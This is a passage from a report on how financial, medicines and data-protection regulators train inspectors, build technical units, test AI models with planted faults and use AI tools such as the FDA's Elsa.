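Much of the training in the study teaches staff to use AI in their own work. The central bank of the Philippines set targets for 25% of its staff to attend AI workshops by 2025 and 90% to have advanced AI capabilities by 2029. The 90% target must include many people who will never inspect a bank, and Crisanto and colleagues do not explain what the bank counts as advanced. Indonesia's regulator has published a definition for the financial sector, in which advanced means being able to use AI applications and interpret their results. The Philippine bank is also starting to check whether staff trained in AI build useful tools that their colleagues use. That is sensible for a programme meant to save time, but it does not test whether anyone can examine a bank's model.

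A supervisor who uses a chatbot to summarise 200 pages of board minutes learns to check the summary against the minutes. That practice does not teach the supervisor to examine a credit model, which requires finding out whether the bank tested the model on loans it had not learned from, and what happened to the applicants the bank rejected. An authority that counts courses in both skills as "AI training" could reach its 90% target and still have nobody who can read a validation report.

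The two skills do overlap. Someone who has built even a small model has probably seen its score jump because of a mistake in the data, and will be suspicious of high scores afterwards. According to the study, supervisors need a good grasp of the underlying model when a bank uses AI for something critical, such as calculating its capital requirements. The study's model table includes lessons for front-line supervisors on the risks of machine learning models, but it assigns the validation of models to AI engineers, whose job in the table is to help the authority deploy its own tools.

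The simplest safeguard is for an authority to report both the share of staff who have learned to use AI and the share of inspectors who have passed a test on examining it. An authority that can report only the first figure is not yet training its inspectors to examine AI.

### Courses for medicines inspectors

Medicines inspectors share more of their training across borders than most inspectors do. In Europe, the EMA and the national agencies pool courses through the EU Network Training Centre, and a working group of inspectors at the EMA also organises joint events. The EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026) lists five courses for manufacturing inspectors in 2025, on quality risk management, quality control laboratories, writing inspection reports, data integrity, and advanced therapies such as gene and cell treatments. None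 was about AI, although the working group was drafting rules on it that year.

Two of the five skills are still good preparation for examining machine learning systems. An inspector who can trace who changed a laboratory result can also trace who opened a test data set, and a finding about a model must be written as well as any other.

Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the working group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that it was developing a training and competency curriculum for EU manufacturing inspectors. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, has reported that the group is also reviewing its expertise in computerised systems and AI and bringing specialists together. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of the group that steers data and AI policy for Europe's medicines agencies, mention AI training planned with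 the IncreaseNet project. The plans cover different "user profiles" and the sharing of AI tools, so the training seems to be more about using AI than inspecting it.

The international PIC/S scheme reaches further, with 57 participating authorities at the start of 2026. Its expert circle on computerised systems has trained inspectors since 2002 and shares recordings with members. According to PIC/S's *Calendar*, Japan's regulator held a three-day seminar for foreign inspectors in Tokyo in September 2026, partly on the draft annex on AI. The scheme held its own annual seminar, on digital transformation in manufacturing, in Istanbul in November. GMP Publishing reported that members supported a new expert circle on AI at the committee meeting just before that seminar. They also revised the scheme's founding document, which PIC/S says strengthens the role of its Inspectorates' Academy in promoting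 consistent qualification of inspectors.

A seminar reaches a few people from each country for a few days, so its effect depends on what they do after they return. The authorities in the Financial Stability Institute's study often ask staff returning from a secondment to write a report or hold a workshop. An inspectorate could ask the same of anyone it sends to a seminar, and could also ask them to bring back a mock file.

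### What Annex 22 would have inspectors check

Annex 22, the planned European and PIC/S guidance on AI in medicines manufacturing, was still a draft in November 2026. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reported on 4 November that the 2025 consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reported that the inspectors' working group planned to give the European Commission a final text by the end of 2026. In June, the EMA expected publication in early 2027. Until the annex takes effect, inspectors who find a badly tested model have to base the finding on existing rules, such as Annex 11 on computerised systems.

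The scope may still change. The draft excludes from critical work generative models and any model that keeps learning in use or can give different outputs for the same input. Cuddy said the drafters were considering whether to judge a model by its effect on product quality and patients instead. In *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked experts for the workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July whether safeguards can reliably catch fabricated data from generative models, and whether some decisions are so critical that no safeguard would be enough.

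Trainers can start before the answers are known. Cuddy pointed out that many of the annex's ideas about data correspond to principles that inspectors already apply, such as data integrity and validation. The draft rules on testing and monitoring are also specific enough to build exercises from. The table lists some of these rules and pairs each with a fault that a trainer could plant in the file of a firm that uses a camera and a model to reject cracked vials.

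| Draft rule | Planted fault | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| People who have seen the test data stay out of training the model, or work in a pair with someone who has not | One data scientist did both, alone | The same name in the access log and the training record |
| The firm documents and justifies any test data it leaves out | The results cover 960 of the 1,000 planned vials | The totals in the test plan and the report |
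| The firm reviews which features led the model to its decisions | The model reacts to the printed label instead of the crack | Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model, in an appendix |
| A model that is unsure should be able to answer "undecided" | The factory lowered the confidence threshold after too many such answers | Different settings in the test report and on the production line |
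| If the firm relies on an operator's checks and has tested the model less, it monitors the operator | The operator has approved 2,000 outputs out of 2,000 | The approval log |
| The firm monitors the system for changes in its surroundings | New lamps above the line, and no check afterwards | The maintenance record |

A generalist can find most of these by comparing two documents. Checking the heat maps takes someone who knows what a crack looks like. The approval log is ambiguous, because 2,000 approvals could reflect either a very good model or an operator who isn't checking. The inspector has to ask whether the firm ever puts a wrong output in the queue to test whether the operator stops it.

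### Practising on cases

Inspectors traditionally learn by watching colleagues. Under the EU's joint training visits, a trainee from one country can observe an inspection in another. But few inspections so far have involved a machine learning system, so a trainee might wait a long time to observe one. Mock cases fill this gap, and the best are based on things that went wrong.

Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, described a case in Pharmaceutical Online. A drug manufacturer used an AI tool to rate how serious each production problem was. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. Then somebody sorted several months of ratings by site and saw that one site had never had a problem rated high-risk. The developers had trained the tool on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool did not find words it knew, such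 as "sterile", it rated the problem low or medium.

A trainer can turn this into a two-part exercise. In the morning, trainees judge 12 ratings from the packaging site, and most will accept all 12. In the afternoon, they get 300 ratings from three sites and a spreadsheet. If 15% of problems at the other sites are high-risk, a site with 20 problems would have no high-risk ones by chance about 4% of the time, and a site with 80 almost never would. The trainees still cannot write the finding, because packaging might really be less dangerous than sterile production. They first have to ask a process expert to rate a sample of the packaging problems without seeing the tool's answers.

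The exercise teaches inspectors a habit they don't learn from reading individual files. They usually pull a few records and examine each closely, but in this exercise each record passes that examination.

### Testing with planted faults

Authorities mostly evaluate training by asking participants about it. The ECB uses surveys and interviews, and other authorities look at certificates, appraisals or promotions. Crisanto and colleagues also suggest tests before and after a course. Their list of methods omits the test closest to an inspector's job, which is to give an inspector files with known faults and count how many they find.

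Suppose an inspectorate has 20 inspectors to train and can teach ten in spring and ten in autumn. Before the spring course, all 20 read 15 short extracts from mock files, spending an hour on each. Ten of the extracts each contain one major fault, and the other five contain none. After the course, all 20 read 15 new extracts. Half the inspectors get the two sets in the opposite order, so that an easier set cannot make the course look good. The results might be as follows.

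| Group | Faults found, first round | Faults found, second round | False alarms, first round | False alarms, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in spring | 45 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 5 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Waiting for autumn | 45 of 100 | 53 of 100 | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

The trained group found 25 more faults, but the waiting group also found eight more, perhaps because they had got used to the format. The course therefore accounts for about 17 of the 25. The 95% range for that gain runs from roughly 4 to 30, and the uncertainty is somewhat larger than this because each inspector's ten results tend to be similar. A manager can conclude that the course helped, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

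The clean extracts are there to measure false alarms, since an inspector who reports a major fault in every file will find all the planted ones. If false alarms had risen from five to 20, the course would have done more to make inspectors suspicious than to improve their judgement, and firms would have had to make needless corrections.

The scores are too imprecise to grade individuals. For an inspector who finds seven faults out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 40% to 89%. Using the scores in appraisals would also give inspectors a reason to share the answers.

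Scores on this kind of test are probably too high, because inspectors read more carefully than usual when they know they are being tested. To reduce this effect, the inspectorate can, with the staff's agreement, put an occasional mock file into the normal queue of desk reviews. If the teacher also plants the faults, the test measures whether people remember the course. To avoid this, the inspectorate can have somebody else write the extracts and include a few kinds of fault that the course never mentioned.

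Reading all 30 extracts takes each inspector 30 hours, so the whole test takes 600 hours, or half of one person's annual casework. That is a lot for one course, but it is less time than inspectors would lose by repeating an ineffective course for five years.

### When two inspectors read the same files

Firms also need to get the same answer whichever inspector they are assigned. To check this, a manager can have two inspectors independently read the same 50 files and note which files contain a major fault.

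| | Second inspector: major fault | Second inspector: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspector: major fault | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| First inspector: none | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 files, or 80%. Some of that agreement would happen even if they never opened a file. Each reports a fault in 40% of cases, so two people guessing at that rate would both report one in 16% of files (0.4 × 0.4) and both report none in 36% (0.6 × 0.6). That makes 52% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, gives the share of the remaining distance that the inspectors covered:

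κ = ( observed agreement − chance agreement ) ÷ ( 1 − chance agreement ) = ( 0.80 − 0.52 ) ÷ ( 1 − 0.52 ) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a widely used scale 0.58 is "moderate", but the label is arbitrary, and the consequences for firms are more useful to a manager. When one inspector reports a major fault, the other does so in 15 cases out of 20, so one in four of the firms that must correct a major fault would have passed with the other inspector.

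Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance, which the plain percentage does not. Suppose major faults are rare, and both inspectors find a major fault in two files, neither finds one in 38, and they disagree on ten. Agreement is again 80%, but kappa is only 0.17, because two people who almost always answer "no fault" will agree most of the time by chance. This is a reason to choose a set of files with plenty of faults.

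The manager should also check which inspector reported each disputed fault. Here each inspector reported five faults that the other did not, so neither is stricter overall. If all ten had come from the first inspector, kappa would have been about the same, 0.60, but the disagreements would probably be due to that inspector's lower threshold for calling a fault major.

The two of them should then go through the ten files together. They might find that one of them missed the fault in four files, and that both saw it in the other six but one rated it minor. More training may help with the missed faults. To resolve the differences in rating, the inspectorate needs a written definition of a major fault, with examples, which a course on machine learning will not supply.

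With only one round of 50 files, the 95% interval for this kappa runs from about 0.35 to 0.81, so a rise to 0.70 after a course could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 on either side would take some 270 files, and few inspectorates could spare the time to read that many twice.

Two inspectors can also agree and both be wrong, so the files should contain planted faults. Suppose 28 of the 50 files had one planted fault each, and the inspectors reported no false ones. Each inspector found 20 of the 28 faults (71%). Together they found 25 (89%). The manager now knows that a second reader is well worth having on the riskiest files, and that the next course should start with the three faults both inspectors missed.

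### Keeping the skills current

Inspectors forget what they do not use. In the earlier example of 120 inspections of machine learning systems a year, 60 trained inspectors would lead two each, while 20 would lead six each. An inspectorate with few such cases may do better to train a smaller group thoroughly and send them all the cases than to give everybody five days of training that they will mostly forget. The drawback is that the other inspectors then have to recognise which cases to pass on, which the one-day course for all staff is meant to teach them.

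Training content also goes out of date. Crisanto and colleagues recommend short modules that an authority can replace one at a time, and warn that some skills, such as writing code, may lose value as AI takes them over. A medicines inspectorate that teaches from the draft of Annex 22 will have to revise its module on generative models when the final text appears, but its module on who may see the test data will probably need few changes.

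Testing each inspector on five new extracts a year would show whether scores are falling and which kinds of fault inspectors have started to miss. The inspectorate has to keep writing new extracts because colleagues will share the answers to old ones. Closed inspections are a good source, especially those in which a specialist found something the inspector had overlooked.

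## Setting up an in-house technical unit

Training can teach inspectors when to consult an engineer, but the regulator also needs engineers available to help. An in-house technical unit is a group of specialists inside a regulator who support its inspectors and run tests themselves. Where the regulator places these specialists affects who asks them for help and how long answers take, so it should decide this before buying any equipment.

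### Where the specialists sit

| Design | Who decides the case | How quickly help arrives | How knowledge spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central unit that inspectors call on | The lead inspector, on the unit's advice | After a wait in a queue | Quickly among specialists, slowly to inspectors who never call |
| Specialists inside inspection teams | The lead inspector, with the specialist in the room | At once for small questions, slowly for long tests | Quickly within a team, hardly at all between teams |
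| Centre with outposts | The lead inspector decides the case, and the centre decides how to test | At once for small questions, after a wait for tests | Through the outposted specialists, if they rotate |

A central unit looks slow, but for long jobs it is usually much faster than specialists spread over teams. In the earlier staffing example, 120 inspections a year each took 70 hours of an engineer's time. Suppose the inspectorate has eight engineers with 1,200 hours each for cases, and assigns one to each of eight teams. Each engineer then receives 15 requests a year (λ) and could finish 17.14 (μ), so the engineer is busy 87.5% of the time (ρ). If requests arrive at random and vary a lot in length, a standard formula gives the average wait before work starts:

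Wait = ρ ÷ ( μ − λ ) = 0.875 ÷ ( 17.14 − 15 ) ≈ 0.41 years, or 21 weeks

If the same eight engineers take requests from one shared queue, the average wait falls to about two weeks, according to Erlang's 1917 formula for telephone exchanges. Requests wait longer with separate teams because an engineer in one team can be idle while another team has four requests waiting. More uniform cases would cut the wait by about half under either arrangement.

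The formula doesn't count questions that inspectors never formally submit. An inspector will ask an engineer at the next desk whether a document request looks right, but probably won't fill in a form to ask a stranger in another building. But the only engineer on a team has no colleague to check their code and reports to a manager who cannot judge it.

An authority with eight engineers could place two with its busiest teams for six months at a time and keep six in a central unit. The two placed with teams would answer small questions and pass all testing to the shared queue. They would also report to two managers, which causes trouble when a team leader wants a quick answer and the central unit insists on a proper test plan. A workable rule is that the central unit decides whether a result is valid and the lead inspector decides what it means for the case. An authority with only two specialists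 has little choice but to keep them together.

### Five units and their present state

France's CNIL announced a central AI department of five people within its technology directorate (CNIL, 2023). The department was to explain AI systems to the rest of the authority, identify privacy risks, prepare for the AI Act and build contacts with researchers and companies. It was also to support investigations of complaints and help choose corrective measures.

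By spring 2025 the department had seven people, and a more recent job advertisement, CNIL's *Ingénieure / ingénieur IA au service de l’intelligence artificielle*, lists eight, including the head. The department now reports to two directors, one for technology and one for legal support. The CNIL organisation chart places the inspectors in a third directorate, for investigations and sanctions, so an engineer who helps with an inspection has to work across directorates. MLex's *Stefanini appointed as new AI and tech director at French privacy watchdog* (2026) reported that Rémi Stefanini would take over the technology directorate on 15 April 2026 from a director who had left to run the radio frequency agency.

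Most of the AI work described in the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) is advice to developers. The authority completed a set of 13 guidance sheets with a checklist and published an experimental tool for tracing which open models are derived from which others. Inspectors can also check firms against this guidance. But Thomas Dautieu, the director of legal support, expects the CNIL to become responsible for most high-risk AI systems in France, and three additional people in three years is slow growth for an authority expecting that role.

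The FDA's device centre has its own laboratories, the Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories, which divide their research into 20 programmes. *Regulatory Science Challenges for Generative AI Applications in Medical Devices* (Garcia and Badano, 2024), written by two of the office's scientists, reports that the AI programme was one of the largest in November 2024. The programme develops ways to test devices before sale and in use. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence Program* lists the problems the programme works on, such as how to measure bias, evaluate a model that keeps learning, and monitor devices after sale. The office publishes its methods in a catalogue of "regulatory science tools", which manufacturers may use voluntarily.

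A laboratory that develops a good test method helps every reviewer who uses it, and manufacturers can run the same test before they apply. But developing a test for bias is different work from testing a particular firm's device, and an agency needs staff for both. The FDA's description of the programme gives no headcount, so it does not show how the 2025 cuts affected the laboratories.

The same device centre also houses the Digital Health Center of Excellence, which is easily confused with the laboratories. Its founders meant it to be a store of knowledge on digital products for regulators and industry, according to Medtech Insight's *Head Of New Digital Health Center*. FDA's *Digital Health Center of Excellence* lists the unit's aims as building partnerships, sharing knowledge and developing new regulatory approaches. It is therefore mainly a policy and coordination unit, and a reviewer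 who needs a model rerun would do better to ask the laboratories.

At least four people have led it. The founding director, Bakul Patel, was followed by Brendan O'Leary as acting head and then by Troy Tazbaz, a former Oracle executive, who held the post for two years. Citeline's *Digital Health Head, AI Leader Tazbaz Leaves US FDA* reported that Tazbaz resigned during the change of administration. In December 2025, Aguilar (2025) of the health news site STAT described a continuing exodus that included the acting deputy director, Jessica Paulsen, who had been at the FDA for 15 years. Rick Abramson, a radiologist from the AI imaging firm Annalise.ai, took over in February 2026 (Orr, 2026, *Radiologist Abramson Takes The Reins At Digital Health Center of Excellence*).

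The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) in Seville comes closest to a testing unit. The European Commission launched it in April 2023 to help enforce the Digital Services Act. Its tasks include inspecting platforms' algorithms, running technical tests, advising on data access and doing long-term research (ECAT, 2026). ECAT belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, while the investigators work for another department, DG Connect. DG Connect sends requests and decides the cases, and ECAT's staff help write the technical questions for the platforms, as FedScoop reported.

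This separation lets researchers work on a method for longer than one case lasts. They need that time because, as one of them told FedScoop, nobody has a standard way to evaluate such algorithms. The separation also makes the centre's results hard to judge from outside. Its research is public, and it scheduled its third annual workshop for 25 November 2026, but its contributions to investigations are largely confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much testing its staff (35 people in late 2024) have done.

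The ECB started a SupTech Hub in 2019 to explore technology for bank supervisors and turned the work into a permanent division in 2020. In *Artificial intelligence and supervision* (Machado, 2025), Pedro Machado, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, explained that the ECB had collected more than 100 ideas from supervisors and built the most useful ones. One result is Athena, which searches and summarises millions of pages. Another is the Virtual Lab, an online workspace where supervisors and data scientists from across the euro area build prototypes together and reuse each other's work.

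The ECB's innovation division is a good model for spreading knowledge. All three ECB tools in the programme of the ECB's *Supervision Innovators Conference 2026* (2026) had presenters from both the innovation division and the IT division, so people who knew the supervisors' work shared responsibility with people who could build software. But the division makes tools for supervisors, so its existence does not show that the ECB can examine a bank's own credit model, which is a task for other staff.

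### What a unit needs to test a model

The cheapest way to test a firm's model is to send it cases over the internet and record the answers. But the firm then sees every test case and could give the regulator a different version from the one its customers use. If the unit installs a copy on its own computers, it knows what it is testing and can keep the cases secret, but it also has to protect what may be the firm's most valuable file. If the model is too big to copy, engineers can take their cases to the firm and watch staff there run the model, but they should assume that the firm has kept a copy of the cases.

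Whichever method the unit chooses, it needs a legal right to obtain the model and the software and settings used with it. For example, a program usually resizes a scan and adjusts its brightness before the model receives it. Without that program, a good model can give poor results. A standard request should therefore list the model file, the code that prepares the inputs, and the threshold settings that customers use.

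An X-ray model runs on one powerful workstation, which the unit can keep off the internet to protect patients' scans and the firm's model. Testing one of the largest general-purpose models takes a data centre, so the unit will usually have to work on the developer's servers, under a written agreement on what the developer may log.

A unit that examines medical devices needs standing agreements with several hospitals so that it has independent test data ready, and clinicians to label the scans. It also needs to use the data sparingly. If a firm learns exactly which scans its model got wrong and retrains until it passes, the test no longer measures how the model does on new patients. Garcia and Badano list training to the test as a drawback of fixed test sets. A unit with 1,500 scans could divide them into five sets of 300 and retire a set once a firm has seen detailed results from it.

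The test software can be public even though the data are secret. Since June 2025, the CNIL has been developing one such program, PANAME, with the French cybersecurity agency, the research institute Inria and a government team of data scientists. The project is meant to produce a software library for judging whether a model processes personal data. A shared library means each authority does not have to write its own attack tests, and a firm cannot easily object to a test it could have run itself. Before relying on any such program, a unit should try it on a model with a known fault that a colleague has built in.

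Finally, the unit needs rules that make its results usable as evidence. It should date and sign the test plan before the first run, keep the results of every run, including failed ones, and have a second engineer repeat the test from the written instructions. It should also record the model file's fingerprint, a short code that a standard program calculates from the file. Any change to the file changes the code. If the firm later argues that the unit tested the wrong version, the two sides can compare fingerprints.

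Models that write text need an additional method of evaluation, because two radiologists can describe the same X-ray correctly in different words. Clinicians can judge the reports these models write, but they are expensive and often disagree. A second model can score thousands of reports, and the FDA's laboratories are studying whether an automated judge can do as well as a radiologist. Garcia and Badano warn that validating the judge is burdensome.

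Suppose radiologists read 200 generated reports, chosen to include plenty of errors, and find 40 faulty ones. The automated judge flags 34 of those 40 (85%) and also 16 of the 160 correct reports (10%). The unit then runs it on 5,000 new reports, and it flags 14% of them. Many of these are false alarms, and the true share of faulty reports is lower:

( 0.14 − 0.10 ) ÷ ( 0.85 − 0.10 ) ≈ 5%

Even this figure is uncertain, because the 10% comes from only 160 reports and has a 95% Wilson interval of 6% to 16%. The true error rate could be close to zero or as high as 10%. The radiologists would have to read more reports to reduce this uncertainty, since scoring another 50,000 automatically would not help.

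### One request, from the inspector to the unit and back

Suppose an investigator visits the maker of the X-ray program and finds that version 3.2 was not tested separately on each make of scanner, although the firm's procedure requires this. The missing test is a finding in itself. To learn whether patients are also at risk, the investigator sends the unit one page with the question, the decision that depends on the answer (whether to seek a recall) and the date of that decision.

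An engineer calls back two days later with a list of files to demand from the firm, and asks the investigator to get the fingerprint of the version installed at a hospital. The files arrive in the second week, and their fingerprint matches the hospital's, so the unit has the version that doctors use.

In the third week, the engineer, a statistician and a radiologist write the test plan. They choose 200 scans from each make of scanner, half of them showing a collapsed lung, and the radiologist checks the labels. Before anyone runs the model, the investigator reads the plan to check that the test will answer their question rather than a different one that interests the engineer more.

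The engineer starts with the make of scanner on which the firm reported 95% accuracy. The model is right on 190 of 200 scans, also 95%, which suggests that the unit has set it up properly. If it had scored 70%, the most likely explanation would have been an installation mistake, which the engineer would have had to find before going on. On the second make, the model is right on 132 of 200 scans, or 66%, with a 95% interval of 59% to 72%.

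A second engineer repeats the test, and the unit returns a two-page report in the fifth week. It gives the result, its limits and a sentence the investigator can put in the finding: "Version 3.2 was right on 190 of 200 scans from one make of scanner and on 132 of 200 from the other." The firm replies that the second hospital had compressed its images. The unit obtains the originals and reruns the test. The model is right on 136 of the 200, so compression explains little of the gap.

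The investigator then decides what to recommend and, if that differs from the unit's advice, records the reason on file. The unit sends all inspectors a short anonymous account of the case, and the trainers use the case to make a new mock file. Otherwise, only the investigator and a few specialists would learn from the five weeks of work.

### Tools that do part of the inspector's work

Much of an inspection is reading, and AI tools can now do a large part of it. The FDA introduced its assistant, Elsa, in June 2025 and says the current version, Elsa 4.0, can search large document collections, turn scanned pages into searchable text, analyse data, draw charts and draft documents. Staff can also build their own agents with it. An inspector could ask such a tool to find every mention of version 3.2 in 3,000 pages, compare two patient lists or calculate a confidence interval for each subgroup.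 Engineers can use it to write the code for a test.

Hogan Lovells' *FDA says Agentic AI is used for premarket reviews, inspections, and more* reported that more than 70% of FDA staff had used Elsa by December 2025. The device centre was among the heaviest users. The 70% figure includes anyone who has tried the tool, and does not show how many use it daily or for which tasks. In April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that more than 90% of reviewers were using AI tools, but reviewers are only part of the staff.

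Bank supervisors are also using AI tools. The ECB's Heimdall reads the questionnaires that banks submit about new board members, translates them and highlights passages for a supervisor to check. The ECB reported that assistants for data queries and document reviews were already available in 2025. In an S&P Global report on AI in supervision, Fernández, Charnay and colleagues describe a central bank whose AI agent cut the time for a risk review from a week to less than a day.

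When the FDA's AI tool Elsa was new, the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, cited its speed, quoting a reviewer who needed six minutes for work that had taken two to three days. Officials who spoke anonymously to Regulatory Focus (2025) had mixed impressions of the tool. An authority can measure such a tool's accuracy the way it tests its inspectors, by planting faults in mock files. The tool can read hundreds of extracts in the time an inspector takes to read one, so the test can use many more extracts and give a much more precise result. If the tool finds 270 of 300 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 86% to 93%. The authority should also include clean extracts, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

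The FDA is more cautious about using AI during site visits. At a conference in 2026, officials said that inspectors could not yet rely on AI in real time and that AI made no regulatory decisions, though they did not rule this out for the future (Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*). But AI already influences which firms get a thorough inspection, because it helps identify low-risk sites for a trial of one-day inspections. To check those choices, the agency could fully inspect a random sample of these sites. If it fully inspected 60 of them and found no serious problems, up to about 5% of the low-risk sites could still have one.

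Machado also warned that staff who routinely accept a tool's answers may lose the ability to challenge them, and that banks increasingly use AI to write the documents that supervisors use AI to read. One model can produce a validation report with matching totals and every section in place, and another may find nothing wrong with it. Machado recommends sampling the raw data, comparing the bank's account with independent figures, and questioning anything that looks too neat. An inspector who has practised on files with planted faults should find this easier than one who has only read summaries.

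### When the supplier is also a regulated firm

Elsa originally ran on Anthropic's Claude. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. The health department then cut off its employees' access to Claude, and Elsa began to move to Google's Gemini. An FDA employee told NOTUS that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", because reviewers had spent a year learning to write instructions for Claude (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*). *Elsa's AI Model Migration*, by the lawyers Chew and Yang (2026), criticised the speed of the change and its lack of transparency.

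A device maker that replaced the model inside its product would have to show that the new one worked as well. The same check would have protected the FDA's reviewers. An authority can keep its instructions and test files in a form that works with any supplier's model, and run them on a second model every few months, so that it knows in advance how a forced change would affect its work.

The FDA has become more dependent on the tool since then. In 2025 a reviewer told NOTUS that Elsa had no access to agency files, partly because the FDA did not want Anthropic's engineers to see them. In 2026 the agency combined more than 40 systems for applications and submissions into one platform, HALO, and began connecting Elsa to it. The FDA says the models do not train on the data that firms submit, and Elsa runs in a secure part of Google's cloud. But if Elsa becomes the main way into the agency's files,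 losing it could stop reviews rather than just inconvenience staff.

Three people behind the project had also left by late July 2026: Makary, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer. A specialist quoted in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) called the leadership of AI across the agency unclear. The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI (RAPS, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*).

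There are few suppliers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed about 350 financial firms, 140 AI vendors and 130 authorities between October 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of respondents across all three groups relied on OpenAI, according to a Reuters article in The Standard. The share in industry was 76%. If "industry" means the firms and vendors together, and every respondent answered the question, the share among authorities would be only about 43%.

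Dependence on a supplier matters most when the authority also supervises that supplier. The AI Office, for example, supervises OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as developers of general-purpose models. If an authority used one of their products to write its findings, the supplier could in principle learn from the inspectors' questions what they suspected. The inspectors would also have a reason to hesitate before ordering the model's withdrawal, because they would lose their own tool.

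One answer is to run an open model, whose files anyone can download, on the authority's own computers. Fernández and colleagues found that many supervisors want this control over their data and models. But they also cite research from the Bank for International Settlements in which authorities that used public cloud services were about 47% more likely to have working AI tools, though part of that difference may reflect bigger budgets. A sensible compromise is to use an open model in house for case files and draft findings, and commercial models for public documents and code that contains no confidential data.

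An authority also needs someone who can judge whether a tool is good enough to buy. In a survey of 148 financial supervisors that Fernández and colleagues cite, 54% said they lacked the capability to assess AI-based tools and models. A technical unit that can examine a bank's model can also examine the authority's own chatbot, and should do so before the authority signs the contract. The ECB requires an internal risk assessment even for a prototype in its Virtual Lab.

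### How units go wrong

The most common mistake is probably to call the unit too late. If the investigator in the X-ray case had asked for help only after the visit, the firm might have replaced version 3.2 by then, and nobody would have had a copy of it. Investigators can avoid this with a short call to the unit before every document request that involves a machine learning system. At half an hour each, 120 such calls take 60 hours a year, less time than one full test.

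Policy work is harder to resist, because it comes from senior people and has deadlines. Ministers want a briefing, a committee wants comments on a draft standard, and the specialists are the only ones who understand the subject. A unit of eight with 1,200 hours each has 9,600 hours a year. If two thirds of that goes to guidance and meetings, the remaining 3,200 hours are enough for about 45 tests at 70 hours each, which is fewer than one a week. The CNIL's department risks having its testing crowded out in this way, because supporting investigations is only one of its many tasks. An authority can set a minimum share of hours for cases and publish the actual share.

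Many small units also depend on one person who built the test software and knows why it works. If that person has a 15% chance of leaving each year, the chance of losing them within three years is 39%. If two people can run every test, the chance of losing both in that time is about 15%, and lower if the authority replaces the first one promptly. Having the second engineer repeat each test from written instructions therefore checks the result and shows whether anybody else could take over.

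Case teams can also ignore a unit's advice, sometimes for good reasons. A 40-page report may arrive after the hearing, or an engineer may call a result "suggestive" without telling the inspector whether to act. But a lead inspector may also drop a finding because it is hard to explain to a lawyer. Managers can use the written reasons on file to see which problem is most common. If inspectors overrule the unit in 12 of 40 cases, usually because the advice came too late, the unit needs more people or shorter reports. If they usually found the advice too complicated, a lawyer should sit with the unit while it drafts.

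## Bringing in outside experts

A technical unit of eight people will not include a dermatologist, a specialist in farm loans and an expert in attacking language models. Whether the inspectorate should employ such a person depends mostly on how many hours a year it would need them. The 120 inspections a year in the earlier staffing example kept three statisticians busy full time. But if ten of those inspections concern skin cancer and each takes 30 hours of a dermatologist's time, the inspectorate needs a dermatologist for only 300 hours a year, or 40 days. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate, pays its outside experts at most €450 a day plus travel, according to its *Call for Expressions of Interest* (2025). At that rate, the dermatologist would cost €18,000 a year before travel.

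Outside experts can also help during temporary peaks in workload, or give a second opinion on a system that the inspectorate itself approved. In all these cases, the inspectorate can have outsiders run the test and still decide for itself what the result means. Most problems with outside experts start when the inspectorate delegates that decision too.

### A rule for who should audit

Stein and colleagues, whose staffing estimates appear above, also proposed a three-step rule for deciding who does each part of an audit. The parts are developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and each can go to a different auditor. The auditor can be the public body, an outsider the public body appoints, an outsider the audited firm picks, or the firm's own staff.

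1. Ask how critical the audit is. It is critical if the system could seriously harm people outside the firm, if the risks are still uncertain, if checking the firm's claims costs a lot, or if the evidence would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A critical audit needs the public body or its appointees. An auditor chosen by the firm will do only if experts understand the risks well and have a standard way to test for them.
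2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them at reasonable cost. A large number of audits with little sensitive information favours private auditors.
3. Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

The rule balances independence against efficiency. An auditor appointed by the regulator has to do good work to be appointed again, but one picked by the firm has a reason to be lenient. However, private auditors can usually add staff faster than a public body. The table applies the rule to a bank's credit model and to a frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) that the auditor has to examine with access to its code and parameters.

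| | Bank's credit model | Frontier model, with inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Limited, mostly to people wrongly refused a loan or given one they cannot repay | Possibly catastrophic, though experts disagree |
| Uncertainty about the risks | Low, after decades of records on who repaid | High |
| Cost of checking | Moderate, since the bank holds the records | High, with few standard methods |
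| Sensitivity of the evidence | Personal data and business secrets | Model parameters, and results that show how to misuse the model |
| Number of audits | Large | Small |
| Suitable auditor | The bank's own validators or a firm it hires, with the supervisor checking a sample | The regulator, with experts it appoints |

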